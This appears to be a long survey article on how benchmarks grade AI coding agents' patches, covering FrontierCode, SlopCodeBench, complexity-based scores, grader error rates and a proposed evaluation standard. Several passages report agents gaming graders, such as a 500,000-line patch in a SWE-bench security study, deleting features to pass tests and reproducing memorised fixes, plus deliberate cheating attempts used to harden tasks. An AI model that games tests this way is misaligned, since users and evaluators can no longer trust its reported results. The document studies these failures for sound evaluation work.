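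Researchers also tried 88 ways of measuring how long code stays unchanged. Code from agents that developers supervise closely, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. Whether Devin's code lasted longer depended on the method, partly because one pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines. Even a reliable result would be hard to interpret, since a line may stay unchanged because it works, because nobody uses it or because nobody dares to change it.

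Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to its own merges, but Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of all later commits that modified agent code. Agents often correct their own recent mistakes, but most changes to existing code are ordinary development, which people still mostly do.

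## Benchmarks that grade the quality of a patch as well as its correctness

A benchmark has to grade a patch immediately, so it can't wait the weeks or months it takes for merges, reverts and later corrections to show how good the patch was. In 2026 researchers tried three ways to do this. One calculates a score from the source code, another checks the patch against criteria that the project's maintainers wrote, and the third makes the agent keep building on its own earlier code.

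### A score calculated from complexity

Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, measured maintainability by **cyclomatic complexity**, which is one more than the number of decision points in a piece of code, such as `if` statements and loops. Their score is

M = exp(−0.15 × max(0, complexity of the patched file − complexity of the reference)).

If the patched file has a complexity of 10 and the reference has 6, the difference is 4 and M = exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. Each extra decision point multiplies the score by about 0.86. A patch that is no more complex than the reference scores 1, and one that does not compile scores 0.

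The formula needs no human judgement and very little computation, but it gives high scores to simple code regardless of what the code does. Suppose the developers repaired a faulty feature by adding a condition, which gave the file a complexity of 6, and an agent deleted the feature, which left a complexity of 4. The difference is −2, the formula replaces it with 0, and M = exp(0) = 1, the maximum score. Most of the deletions that Kali made would have scored 1 for the same reason. The unrepaired `absolute` function, which has no decision points, would also score 1, as would a table pairing a million negative numbers with their opposites.

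Shah and Sharma tried the formula on 40 bugs from QuixBugs and 90 from Defects4J, with one patch per bug from each of four small open models. They scored maintainability for every patch that compiled, whether or not it passed the tests. Their security score uses the same formula, with warnings from a static analyser in place of complexity, and their speed score compares each model with the fastest. Their "Quality Index" is a weighted sum of the four scores.

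| Model | Correct | Maintainability | Security | Speed | Index, equal weights | Index, correctness 50% | Index, correctness 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.154 | 0.856 | 0.878 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.533 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.308 | 0.897 | 0.923 | 0.480 | 0.652 | 0.537 | 0.675 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.400 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.240 | 0.605 | 0.537 | 0.619 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.323 | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.727 | 0.593 | 0.754 |

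The smallest model repaired only 20 of the 130 bugs. Even if all 20 of those patches scored 1 for maintainability, at least 82% of its maintainability total came from patches that failed the tests. This helps explain why the four models look nearly equal in this column, although the best one repaired 52 bugs.

With equal weights, the smallest model also ranks above the 14B model, because it is four times as fast. Shah and Sharma cite the changing ranks to warn that the choice of weights can decide the result. In an earlier version, they scaled speed so that the slowest model got 0 and the fastest got 1, and the model with the fewest correct patches came first overall. They changed the scaling, but that model still comes first when correctness counts for only 20%.

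Giving a failed patch no credit for maintainability would remove most of this distortion, but it would not catch a deletion that passes the tests. On Defects4J, Shah and Sharma ran only the tests that expose each bug, so a patch could remove a feature that other tests covered and still score 1 for both correctness and maintainability.

### FrontierCode's criteria

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark in June 2026 that gives a patch no credit for quality unless it meets the essential requirements. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover six aspects of a patch.

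| Axis | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Hidden tests run on the patched program. On open-ended tasks, a language model may adapt the tests to the patch. |
| Regression safety | Commands, such as a run of the project's own tests, must finish without an error. |
| Mechanical cleanliness | The project's build, formatting and style commands must finish without an error. |
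| Test correctness | The tests that the agent wrote must fail on the unfixed code. |
| Scope | The patch must stay within limits on which files it touches and how much it changes. |
| Code quality | A language model reads the patch, compares it with a written criterion and gives a score that must reach a threshold. |

The maintainer marks a criterion as a **blocker** if failing it would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, and as a non-blocker otherwise. Most blockers concern correctness, but some concern performance or scope. Non-blockers include readability and type safety. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other patch scores the total weight of the criteria it meets.

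Suppose a task has three blockers with weights of 40, 20 and 20 and two non-blockers with weights of 10 each. A patch that fails only one non-blocker scores 90%. A patch that fails only one 20-point blocker scores 0, although a plain weighted sum would give it 80%. FrontierCode also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker. Because a failing patch scores 0 and a passing patch can still lose points on non-blockers, the pass rate is never lower than the average score.

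### Testing the agent's tests, limiting the change and adapting the hidden tests

Maintainers usually want a new test with each bug fix, but an agent can add one that checks nothing useful. FrontierCode therefore runs the agent's tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, as a benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests do.

The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it is easy to satisfy. A test that fails on every program would satisfy it, so the test must also pass on the patched code. And if a task asks for a new function, any test that calls the function fails on the old code simply because the function does not exist yet.

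The maintainer can limit a patch's scope by listing files that it may, may not or must change, and by capping the number of changed lines or files. A language model can also check that a change stays within, for example, a single function. These limits would have caught the 500,000-line patch that an agent submitted in the SWE-bench security study, whatever it did to the tests.

SWE-Bench Pro tried to avoid false rejections with long lists of requirements, while FrontierCode adapts the tests. Its task descriptions are about a third as long, and the agent has to infer much of what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would. A tool called mutagent then uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the patched program, so that differences in names or error wording do not affect the results. In the pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation`, such a tool could change the import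 to whatever name the agent had chosen.

The drawback is that a language model now affects the test of correctness. If it edits too freely, it could remove the requirement that a wrong patch would have failed to meet. Lu and colleagues give no error rate for this step.

### The LOG_WARNING task

One published task shows what these criteria can detect that tests cannot. A C++ project that checks data files against a schema printed warnings from many places in its code, and the maintainer wanted them all to go through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function should add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error, the channel for diagnostic messages.

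Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer's solution calls `LOG_WARNING()` once and chains all the lines to that call. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used `LOG_WARNING()` for the first line and sent the rest directly to standard error, `std::cerr`. It probably did this because calling the new function for every line would have repeated the prefix.

The two versions print the same text. But if the project later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer made the single chain a blocking requirement, so the model's patches scored 0.

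Tests of the program's output can't distinguish these versions. The complexity formula can't either, because neither version adds a decision point. The instructions support the criterion, since they required every warning message to go through the function, and the later lines are part of the message. Still, a score of 0 is severe for a fault that would be fixed after one review comment. As in METR's study of maintainers, the agents had no chance to revise their patches.

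### Cheating on purpose

A list of criteria can be too lenient or too rigid, just as a test suite can. Lu and colleagues describe a procedure for finding both faults before adding a task to the benchmark.

1. The author explains the reason for each criterion, and uses ordinary tests for anything that a program can check reliably.
2. The author imitates a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a passing score with a solution that is deliberately wrong or incomplete. Cognition also has Devin look for ways to cheat.
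3. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the criteria are too rigid.
4. The author writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, which shows whether the criteria separate better patches from worse ones.
5. An experienced reviewer and then a Cognition researcher check the task. For a random subset, researchers solve the task themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

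The second step resembles the SWE-ABS method of writing tests against deliberately wrong patches, and the third goes further than most earlier benchmarks. SWE-bench's makers, for instance, confirmed only that the reference patch passed. The weakness is that the same person writes the criteria and comes up with the alternatives. An author who believes there is one proper way to structure a change is unlikely to submit a different structure as the valid alternative.

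### Scores from June to November 2026

Cognition ran each model five times at every reasoning setting and reported each model's average score at its best setting. On Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150.

Cognition selected the Diamond tasks for difficulty, which explains part of the low scores; the quality criteria may explain the rest. The headline score does not separate wrong code from working code that a maintainer would refuse. Diamond also has only 50 tasks, so the margin of error around 13.4% could be as large as nine points either way, and the ranking of the leaders was only weakly supported.

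The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode in the same month, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8. The two models scored 80.3% and 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, so FrontierCode separated them much more clearly, as one would expect of a harder test.

Version 1.1 penalizes unfair internet use. According to Epoch AI, it reports only the 100-task and 150-task sets, so it does not directly update the Diamond figure.

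Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, added security patches and performance improvements and drew on 55% more projects. Compared with version 1.1, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. It also has 43% more blockers, many of them for **thoroughness**, which means meeting conditions that the instructions do not state but that an agent should be able to infer. For example, if a report describes a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, a thorough patch corrects both.

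| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new best score of 49.1% on version 2.0 in November, with Claude Fable 5.2. This score is not directly comparable with the earlier 13.4%, because the tasks, the subset and the criteria all changed. The nearest comparison is on the 100-task set, where the best score went from 34.3% in June to, most likely, the 54.6% in the table. Even on that set, version 1.1 had changed the rule about internet use.

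Adding blockers lowers scores even if the models are as good as before. A model that has a 95% chance of meeting each blocker, independently of the others, meets all of them 60% of the time when there are ten and 49% of the time when there are fourteen. But the eight models in the table fell by different amounts under version 2.0, from 9 points to 27. The gap between the best and the worst grew from 11 points to 28, which makes the benchmark more useful for comparing models.

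The thoroughness criteria conflict somewhat with the audits of SWE-bench. OpenAI counted it as a flaw when a test checked behaviour that the issue did not mention, whereas FrontierCode includes such checks on purpose. The two positions are compatible if the requirement can be inferred from the code. An agent can find a second copy of a bug by searching the project, but the agent in the SymPy task `nthroot_mod` could not have known that the tests covered two other issues. Whether a criterion is fair by this standard is a judgement, which Cognition leaves to the maintainer and its own reviewers.

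### Objections to FrontierCode

Outsiders cannot check that judgement because the tasks are private. Lu and colleagues kept them private to avoid contamination, which is a good reason given how many models had learned SWE-bench's fixes, and offered to evaluate any developer's model. But secrecy offers limited protection, because the projects and many of the changes on which the tasks are based are public. Rewriting the solutions probably helps more. The reference solution differs from the change that the project merged in 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, compared with 60% in version 1.0.

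Cognition found subtle errors in many of the merged changes, and its audit of one exposed a security vulnerability, which it reported to the project. Some code that maintainers accepted would therefore probably fail FrontierCode's criteria. METR adjusted its scores to account for human patches that maintainers rejected, but Lu and colleagues report no score for human contributors, so nobody knows how far below 100% a competent human would score.

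Cognition also has a commercial interest in what the benchmark measures. It sells an agent that works with little supervision, and FrontierCode rewards models for inferring what a user wants from a short request. Epoch AI's reports of the scores do not remove this concern, because Epoch AI takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard and does not run the tasks itself. However, the results do not obviously favor the company. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI lead, and SWE-2, apparently Cognition's own model, fell from third to sixth of the eight models when version 2.0 replaced version 1.1.

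Lu and colleagues state the best-known claim for FrontierCode in two ways. They write in one place that its rate of false acceptances is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another that it makes 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. Misclassifications would also include false rejections.

Datacurve's error rates for SWE-Bench Pro, 8.5% for false acceptances and 24% for false rejections, show how much the two versions differ. On the narrower reading, FrontierCode would accept about 1.6% of wrong patches and might still reject any number of correct ones. On the wider reading, if half of all patches are correct, SWE-Bench Pro misjudges about 16% of them and FrontierCode would misjudge about 3%. (The site Noqta describes Datacurve as finding that SWE-Bench Pro misgrades roughly a third of runs. That figure seems to come from adding the two rates, which apply to different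 groups of patches.)

Cognition made the comparison itself, from records of agents' work on tasks that others cannot see. OpenAI's audit supports the part of the claim about SWE-Bench Pro, but readers have to trust Cognition on FrontierCode's accuracy. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) treats the 81% as the benchmark's real selling point, if it holds up.

### Language models as judges

FrontierCode uses language models to grade code quality, judge some limits of scope and adapt tests. These models can assess properties of code that no test can check, such as the broken chain in the LOG_WARNING task. But their mistakes can be hard to detect, because there is often no agreed answer to check them against.

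Lu and colleagues explain why quality criteria are difficult to improve. A faulty unit test passes a bad patch or fails a good one, and its author can find that patch and correct the test. Under quality criteria, two working solutions may deserve different scores, so the author has to compare several solutions and check whether the better ones score higher. Each author writes four solutions for this purpose. Lu and colleagues also limit the model's role, preferring ordinary tests wherever a program can decide the matter.

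Checking every patch for a task against the same list makes the grading consistent, but the standard isn't objective, because one maintainer's preferences decide what counts as a blocker. Even on the simpler question of whether a patch was correct, the professional developers in Le's 2019 study were unanimous on only 62% of patches. Mergeability also combines several properties, while a pass rate is a single number, so two models with the same pass rate may fail for quite different reasons.

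A language model's scores for patches can be checked against test results where good tests exist. Faros AI, a company that replays its customers' past engineering work to compare coding agents, often cannot run the old tests. Instead, it has a language model score each patch from 0 to 1 against a weighted checklist, without telling the model which agent wrote the patch. To validate these scores, Faros AI had the model grade several hundred patches for about 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and compared its scores with the benchmark's results.

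SWE-Bench Pro's tests are often wrong, so a moderate rate of agreement with them could mean either a poor judge or a good one that disagrees with faulty tests. Patches whose correctness experts have settled by hand, such as the 44 that Meta's security experts read for AutoPatchBench, would test the judge better, but only on correctness. For quality, the natural test is to compare the model's verdicts with those of several maintainers, and the maintainers' verdicts with one another's, on patches that nobody used to write the criteria.

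The evidence from older judges is discouraging but dated. LLM4PatchCorrect discarded more than half of the correct patches it was given, but it ran on a small model.

### Extending the same code again and again

The maintainer's objection in the LOG_WARNING task was a prediction about future changes. A benchmark can test such predictions by asking an agent to make those changes. If the next task were to send all warnings to a file, the mixed version would either fail or require extra work from the agent.

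*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) follows this principle, but it tests adding features rather than repairing bugs. Its 36 hand-written problems are divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and its code from the previous stage, but no record of the earlier conversation. Hidden tests run the program only through its command line or web interface, so the agent can organise the code as it likes.

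In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version searches Python files for simple text patterns. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout its first version has to rewrite much of it to support the other languages.

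Each stage adds new tests and repeats all the tests from earlier stages. The table gives three success rates for some of the 15 models. "All tests" includes the tests from earlier stages, "new tests" excludes them, and "core tests" covers only what the specification states or shows directly.

| Model | All tests | New tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
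| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 473 human projects | – | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

No model solved all the stages of any problem. GPT-5.5 passed the new tests at 55 stages but passed all the tests at only 29, so at 26 stages its new feature worked but something from an earlier stage did not. Some of these failures are carried over, because a mistake that an agent makes at the second stage and never corrects makes the same test fail at every later stage.

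Across the models, the pass rate for core tests dropped from 64.6% at the start of the problems to 35.5% at the end, and the rate for tests of error handling dropped from 80.1% to 62.2%. The average cost of a stage rose 2.2 times. Later stages may also be harder, so these figures do not show how much of the drop was caused by the agents' earlier decisions.

### Measuring how the code decays

Orlanski and colleagues track two signs of decay. **Verbosity** is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. **Structural erosion** is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. For each function,

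mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10 divided by the mass of all functions.

For example, a program might have one function of complexity 12 and 100 lines, and two functions of complexity 4 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 120, 20 and 20, so erosion is 120/160, or 0.75. If the agent splits the large function into four of complexity 3 and 25 lines each, no function exceeds the threshold and erosion falls to 0. Like the complexity formula, erosion does not depend on whether the program works. Orlanski and colleagues report it separately from the pass rates, so tidy code cannot offset failed tests.

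Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent had replaced a standard library call for reading command-line options with a hand-written loop containing a separate copy of the same two branches for each of seven options.

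Orlanski and colleagues compared agents' code with 13,667 versions of 473 public Python projects. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the projects' current code. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects.

They also report that erosion grew five times as fast in agents' code, but the steps they compare differ in size. Each agent step adds a whole feature, whereas the step between two randomly sampled human commits may be a single edit or years of work. Comparing erosion levels is sounder, although the agents' programs are new and the human projects are ones that people have maintained. Neglected human code would probably look worse than those projects.

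### Whether cleaner code was easier to extend

Orlanski and colleagues then gave three models instructions that listed habits to avoid, such as needless checks and over-engineering. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average of 0.34, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human figure of 0.19. The models' usual untidiness therefore depends partly on what users ask for, as METR had suspected of its own rejected patches.

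The code still tended to get worse from stage to stage, by an average of 1.3 percentage points, and the instructions did not help the agents pass more tests. With them, GPT-5.5 passed every test at 18 stages instead of 29, GPT-5.4 at three fewer stages, and GPT-5.3 Codex at the same number. The small differences could be chance, but the tidier programs did not do better, as they should have if low erosion made code easier to extend within three to eight stages.

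There are several possible reasons. The two measures may capture what reviewers dislike more than what makes a program hard to change, or eight stages may be too few for the harm to appear. The instructions may also have led the agents to leave out checks that the hidden tests required, which would have masked any benefit. A clearer experiment would give the same agent the same next task on working programs that differ only in erosion. Until someone runs it, the pass rates at later stages are better evidence of maintainability than either score.

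Two other benchmarks from 2026 have agents repeatedly change existing projects, which is closer to ordinary repair work. Orlanski and colleagues describe EvoClaw as a chain of 98 milestones in which agents build on their own code, with pass rates falling from 80% to 38%. SWE-CI also carries the agent's changes forward through the history of public projects. In both, the agent starts from a structure that people designed, so its early decisions matter less than in SlopCodeBench. SWE-CI's use of public source code also brings back the risk of contamination.

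The newest model in the SlopCodeBench experiments was GPT-5.5, so the 14.8% result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The benchmark's design should stay useful longer than its scores, because researchers can test later models on the same stages and make the same human comparison.

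## What an adequate standard would have to contain

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, published in November 2026, contains the most explicit proposal for a standard. Wu and colleagues audited 39 sources for the paper: 32 studies of how researchers test and judge patches, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, and six earlier surveys.

### What to record about each verdict

A label such as "resolved" can mean that a patch passed a few chosen tests, that it passed the project's whole suite, that it matched the reference patch on generated inputs, or that a person approved it. Wu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to record five things about every verdict:

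- Origin and exposure of the tests: who wrote them, when, and what the repair tool saw of them. A test counts as seen even if the tool learned only whether its patch passed.
- Scope: which behaviour the tests cover, such as the reported bug, older features or memory safety.
- Oracle: what supplied the expected answers, and whether it depends on anything that also shaped the patch, as when one model writes both the patch and the test.
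- Execution: the software versions, the tests that ran, and every skipped test, error and timeout.
- Settling of disputes: who decided unclear cases, by what rule, and which cases stayed open.

For Patch B, which fixed `absolute` only for -3, the record would list two tests by the developers, covering two of about two million inputs, and no later review, so a reader could see at once that nobody had checked -7.

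Wu and colleagues also propose a minimum record for a whole evaluation.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task and exposure | The issue, the version of the code, any changes to the instructions, the model and its training cutoff, and the tests and feedback the tool saw |
| Production of patches | How many patches the tool wrote, how it chose one, when it stopped, and its limits on time and money |
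| Tests | Their origin, the inputs they allow and the source of their expected answers |
| Execution | The environment, the commands, the result of each test, and any retries or unfinished runs |
| Disputes | The input that exposed a fault, the requirement it violates, the decision, the reviewers' confidence and any disagreement |
| Totals | The number of patches left after each check, the variation between runs and the cost of checking |

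Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the protocol improves maintenance decisions. Nor has anyone measured whether two people would fill in the five fields the same way. Wu and colleagues filled them in for the 33 sources that were not surveys and checked the entries only among themselves.

Good reporting also does not make the evidence sufficient, because an evaluator could fill in every field truthfully for a suite that has only one test, and a weak one. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes how DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires evidence to demonstrate the property that the developer claims and to pass review by someone who did not produce it. Wu and colleagues set no such minimum. They also left most security benchmarks out of their audit, and their record has no field for maintainability.

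### Twelve requirements

The table sets out minimum requirements for a standard that covers correctness, security and maintainability. Each one answers a failure that has already occurred.

| Requirement | Failure that makes it necessary | Benchmarks that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | The median GenProg patch passed all its own tests but only 75% of the held-out ones | SWE-bench and most of its successors |
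| Several valid solutions per task | A test rejected every patch without a function called `get_annotation` | FrontierCode |
| Both grader error rates | Audits of passing patches alone can only lower a score | In part: DeepSWE and FrontierCode, as measured by their makers |
| An "uncertain" verdict | The PatchDiff audit could not decide 51 of 77 cases | None; the "suspicious" label in SecureVibeBench comes closest |
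| Attack inputs and harmless inputs | A guard in mruby stopped one crash and left similar ones possible | PatchBench, for C and C++ |
| A check for new weaknesses | Patch G passed its tests but let users run their own commands | In part: PatchBench and SecureVibeBench |
| Limits on scope and regressions | An agent submitted a 500,000-line patch, and 68 of 877 passing patches broke tests in other files | FrontierCode |
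| Maintainers' judgement with a human baseline | Maintainers refused most of the passing AI patches, but also about a third of merged human ones | None; FrontierCode has no baseline, and METR's study was not a standing benchmark |
| Dated or private tasks | Models reproduced published fixes from memory | SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live (dated), FrontierCode (private) |
| Repeated runs | Scores from identical runs differ by up to 6 points | FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE |
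| Cost | Atlantis had four times the budget of its rivals on PatchBench | FrontierCode 2.0, for the agent's cost only |
| Follow-up after merging | Agents' merged changes needed corrections more often than people's | None |

FrontierCode comes closest to meeting the standard on quality and PatchBench on security, but no benchmark combines their checks. Several requirements need more detail than the table gives.

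An adequate standard would need more than one valid solution for each bug. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct machine-written patches, 45 of which differed in their code from the developers' fix. With only one solution, a grader cannot distinguish required behaviour from a detail of that particular fix. With two or more, the grader can disregard any input on which valid solutions disagree when deciding whether a patch fails.

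A benchmark needs grader error rates measured on its own tasks, because a grader's accuracy changes with the tasks. In the SWEPatchTest experiment by Lu and colleagues, test suites written by GPT-5.6-sol rejected 82.6% of wrong patches and accepted 79.2% of correct ones on tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual. On DeepSWE tasks, the same model's suites rejected 96.8% of wrong patches but accepted only 34.3% of correct ones. Lu and colleagues also count unfinished runs in the totals without giving them credit, so failed runs cannot make a grader look more accurate. An unfinished run differs from an uncertain verdict, in which the test ran properly but nobody can say what the right result was.

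Dating the tasks solves only part of the contamination problem. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) separates three questions: whether the solution was available for training, whether the agent could reach it during the test, and whether the grading software put the answer in the prompt. Using recent tasks addresses the first. The second requires blocking network access and removing project history from after the issue was reported, and the third requires inspecting what the agent received.

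**Repeated runs.** Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two agent frameworks on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two settings of randomness. Between the best and worst of ten identical runs, the score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning the models' deliberate randomness off did not remove the variation. They recommend two further measures for a task that an agent solves in c of m runs:

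pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k do. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The last figure matters most to someone who relies on the agent without checking its work.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per task and a 1-point improvement about 36, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). Current practice falls well short. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench requires at least five runs and DeepSWE uses four. Current agents may need fewer runs than Bjarnason and colleagues calculated, because the models they tested were much weaker than today's best and the strongest of the three was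 the most consistent.

Repeating an evaluation is expensive. Shen and colleagues spent about $6,500 to run 11 agents once on PatchBench's 213 tasks, or $2.77 per attempt, so nine runs would have cost about $58,500. Evaluators should publish the cost of grading as well as repair, since a team has to pay for both before it can use a method on every patch.

Automatically linking merges to later fixes greatly overstates the number of faults. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 22.9% of agents' merged pull requests had a later fix to one of the same files within 30 days, but only 4.5% had a fix that corrected the original change. Half of the fixes found in that period came within the first week, so a month is a reasonable minimum for follow-up.

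A standard would also need to fix its counting rules in advance. Rahman and colleagues reran five published designs on one dataset, and each result changed when they altered a single choice. Keyword rules for deciding why someone had changed a line agreed poorly with human labels, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored 0.69 to 0.72.

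### One patch through the procedure

Suppose a web application lets users download documents by name. A function receives the name as the browser sent it, rejects it if it contains `../` (which means "go up one folder"), and opens the file. A user reports that the server cannot find files with spaces in their names. This happens because browsers send a space as `%20` and the function does not convert it back.

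An agent submits Patch H, which inserts `name = unquote_plus(name)` between the check and the line that opens the file. `unquote_plus`, a standard Python function, turns codes such as `%20` into characters and every plus sign into a space. The agent also reformats the rest of the source file.

The benchmark has two valid solutions. Both decode the name before the check and leave plus signs unchanged. They differ on malformed codes such as `%zz`, where the reference patch reports a bad request and the alternative reports a missing file. The numbers below are invented.

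| Stage | Result for Patch H | Stops the patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests: 1 fail-to-pass, 40 pass-to-pass | All 41 pass | No |
| Held-out tests on 12 other names | 2 fail, including `c++.pdf` | Yes |
| 500 harmless generated names, compared with both solutions | 31 differ from both solutions, 6 from the reference only | Yes for the 31; the 6 are uncertain |
| 20 names that try to leave the folder | 8 open a file outside it; none did before the patch | Yes |
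| Static analysis before and after | One warning each time | No |
| Scope limit of 40 changed lines | 214 lines changed | Yes |
| Three maintainers, unaware of the author | None accepts it; two accept the human fix | Yes |

SWE-bench would count Patch H as a success after the first stage. The next two stages expose the patch's fault with plus signs. The six other differences all involve malformed codes, on which the valid solutions disagree, so they do not count against the patch.

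The attack names exposed a more serious fault, which is that Patch H checks for `../` before it decodes the name. The name `%2e%2e/salaries.pdf` passes the check and is then decoded to `../salaries.pdf`, so the server opens a file one folder up. Before the patch, the server would have looked for a folder called `%2e%2e` and found nothing. The comparison with the valid solutions missed the attack because none of the 500 generated names happened to include encoded dots. Static analysis missed it because the analyser had already warned about opening a file whose name came from a user, and the patch didn't change that warning.

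The maintainers also found the original bug in a preview function in the same file. The agent did not fix it there, and no test covers it.

A benchmark should run every stage even after one fails. If evaluation stopped at the held-out tests, the record would include only the error with plus signs, and an agent that fixed it would still leave the security hole. The order of the stages matters more in everyday maintenance, because running the automatic ones first can spare maintainers a review.

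Suppose the agent makes five attempts at this task and two are correct. Its pass@1 is 40%, its pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 70%, and its pass^2 is 1/10 = 10%. The project merges one of the correct patches. Twelve days later, a user reports that names with accented letters fail in an old browser, which encodes them differently, and a developer extends the fix. Nobody had thought of this case, so only the follow-up after the merge would record it.

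### Private tasks or reproducible results

The argument for private tasks is that models learn the fixes to public ones, as OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified showed, and that a company can tune its agent to a public benchmark without copying answers.

But OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro only because 731 of its tasks were public. Outsiders cannot do the same for FrontierCode. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) adds that outsiders also cannot rule out that a company running a closed benchmark chose tasks that favour its own agent.

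Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose secrecy that ends. Their plan is for language models in general, but it would suit repair:

1. The organisers publish the rules, budgets and scoring method, and keep the tasks sealed.
2. They publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the files.
3. Companies commit to a fixed version of their model before anyone outside the organising committee sees a task.
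4. The organisers run every entry with the same software.
5. They then release the tasks, the grading code and the results.

Fixing the version also prevents a company from trying many variants and reporting only the best. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that companies had tested up to 27 private variants on one popular leaderboard before releasing a model.

The main objection to temporary secrecy is the work it requires, since each set of tasks is fresh only once. At FrontierCode's rate of over 40 hours per task, 100 new tasks would take maintainers more than 4,000 hours. The tasks would also need bugs whose fixes had never been public. Temporary secrecy is still the better design, because it protects the measurement during testing and lets outsiders find faulty tests afterward. Auditors have found such tests in every large public benchmark they have examined closely.

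### One score or a profile

A single score lets a buyer compare agents quickly, and it is harder to manipulate than a list of results from which each company can advertise its best. Critics point out that the weights are arbitrary and can decide the ranking, as they did in Shah and Sharma's experiment. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* reports no overall average because its four parts use different scoring methods and their scores are not comparable. Wu and colleagues also do not add up their five fields, because strong evidence in one does not make up for weak evidence in another.

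The two sides agree more than they appear to. A weighted score can let speed or tidiness compensate for a wrong patch, but a score can avoid this by measuring the share of tasks on which a patch passes every essential check. It can be published with the number of failures at each check. PatchBench already does nearly this, with separate pass rates for security and behaviour.

Such a score falls as the standard adds checks, just as extra blockers lower scores on FrontierCode. Scores from versions with different numbers of checks are therefore not comparable, and readers need the profile to explain the difference.

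### Judging a bug that nobody has fixed

A reference patch is a benchmark's best oracle for behaviour not described in the issue. In PatchBench, comparing outputs with those of the reference program caught wrong patches that had passed every other check.

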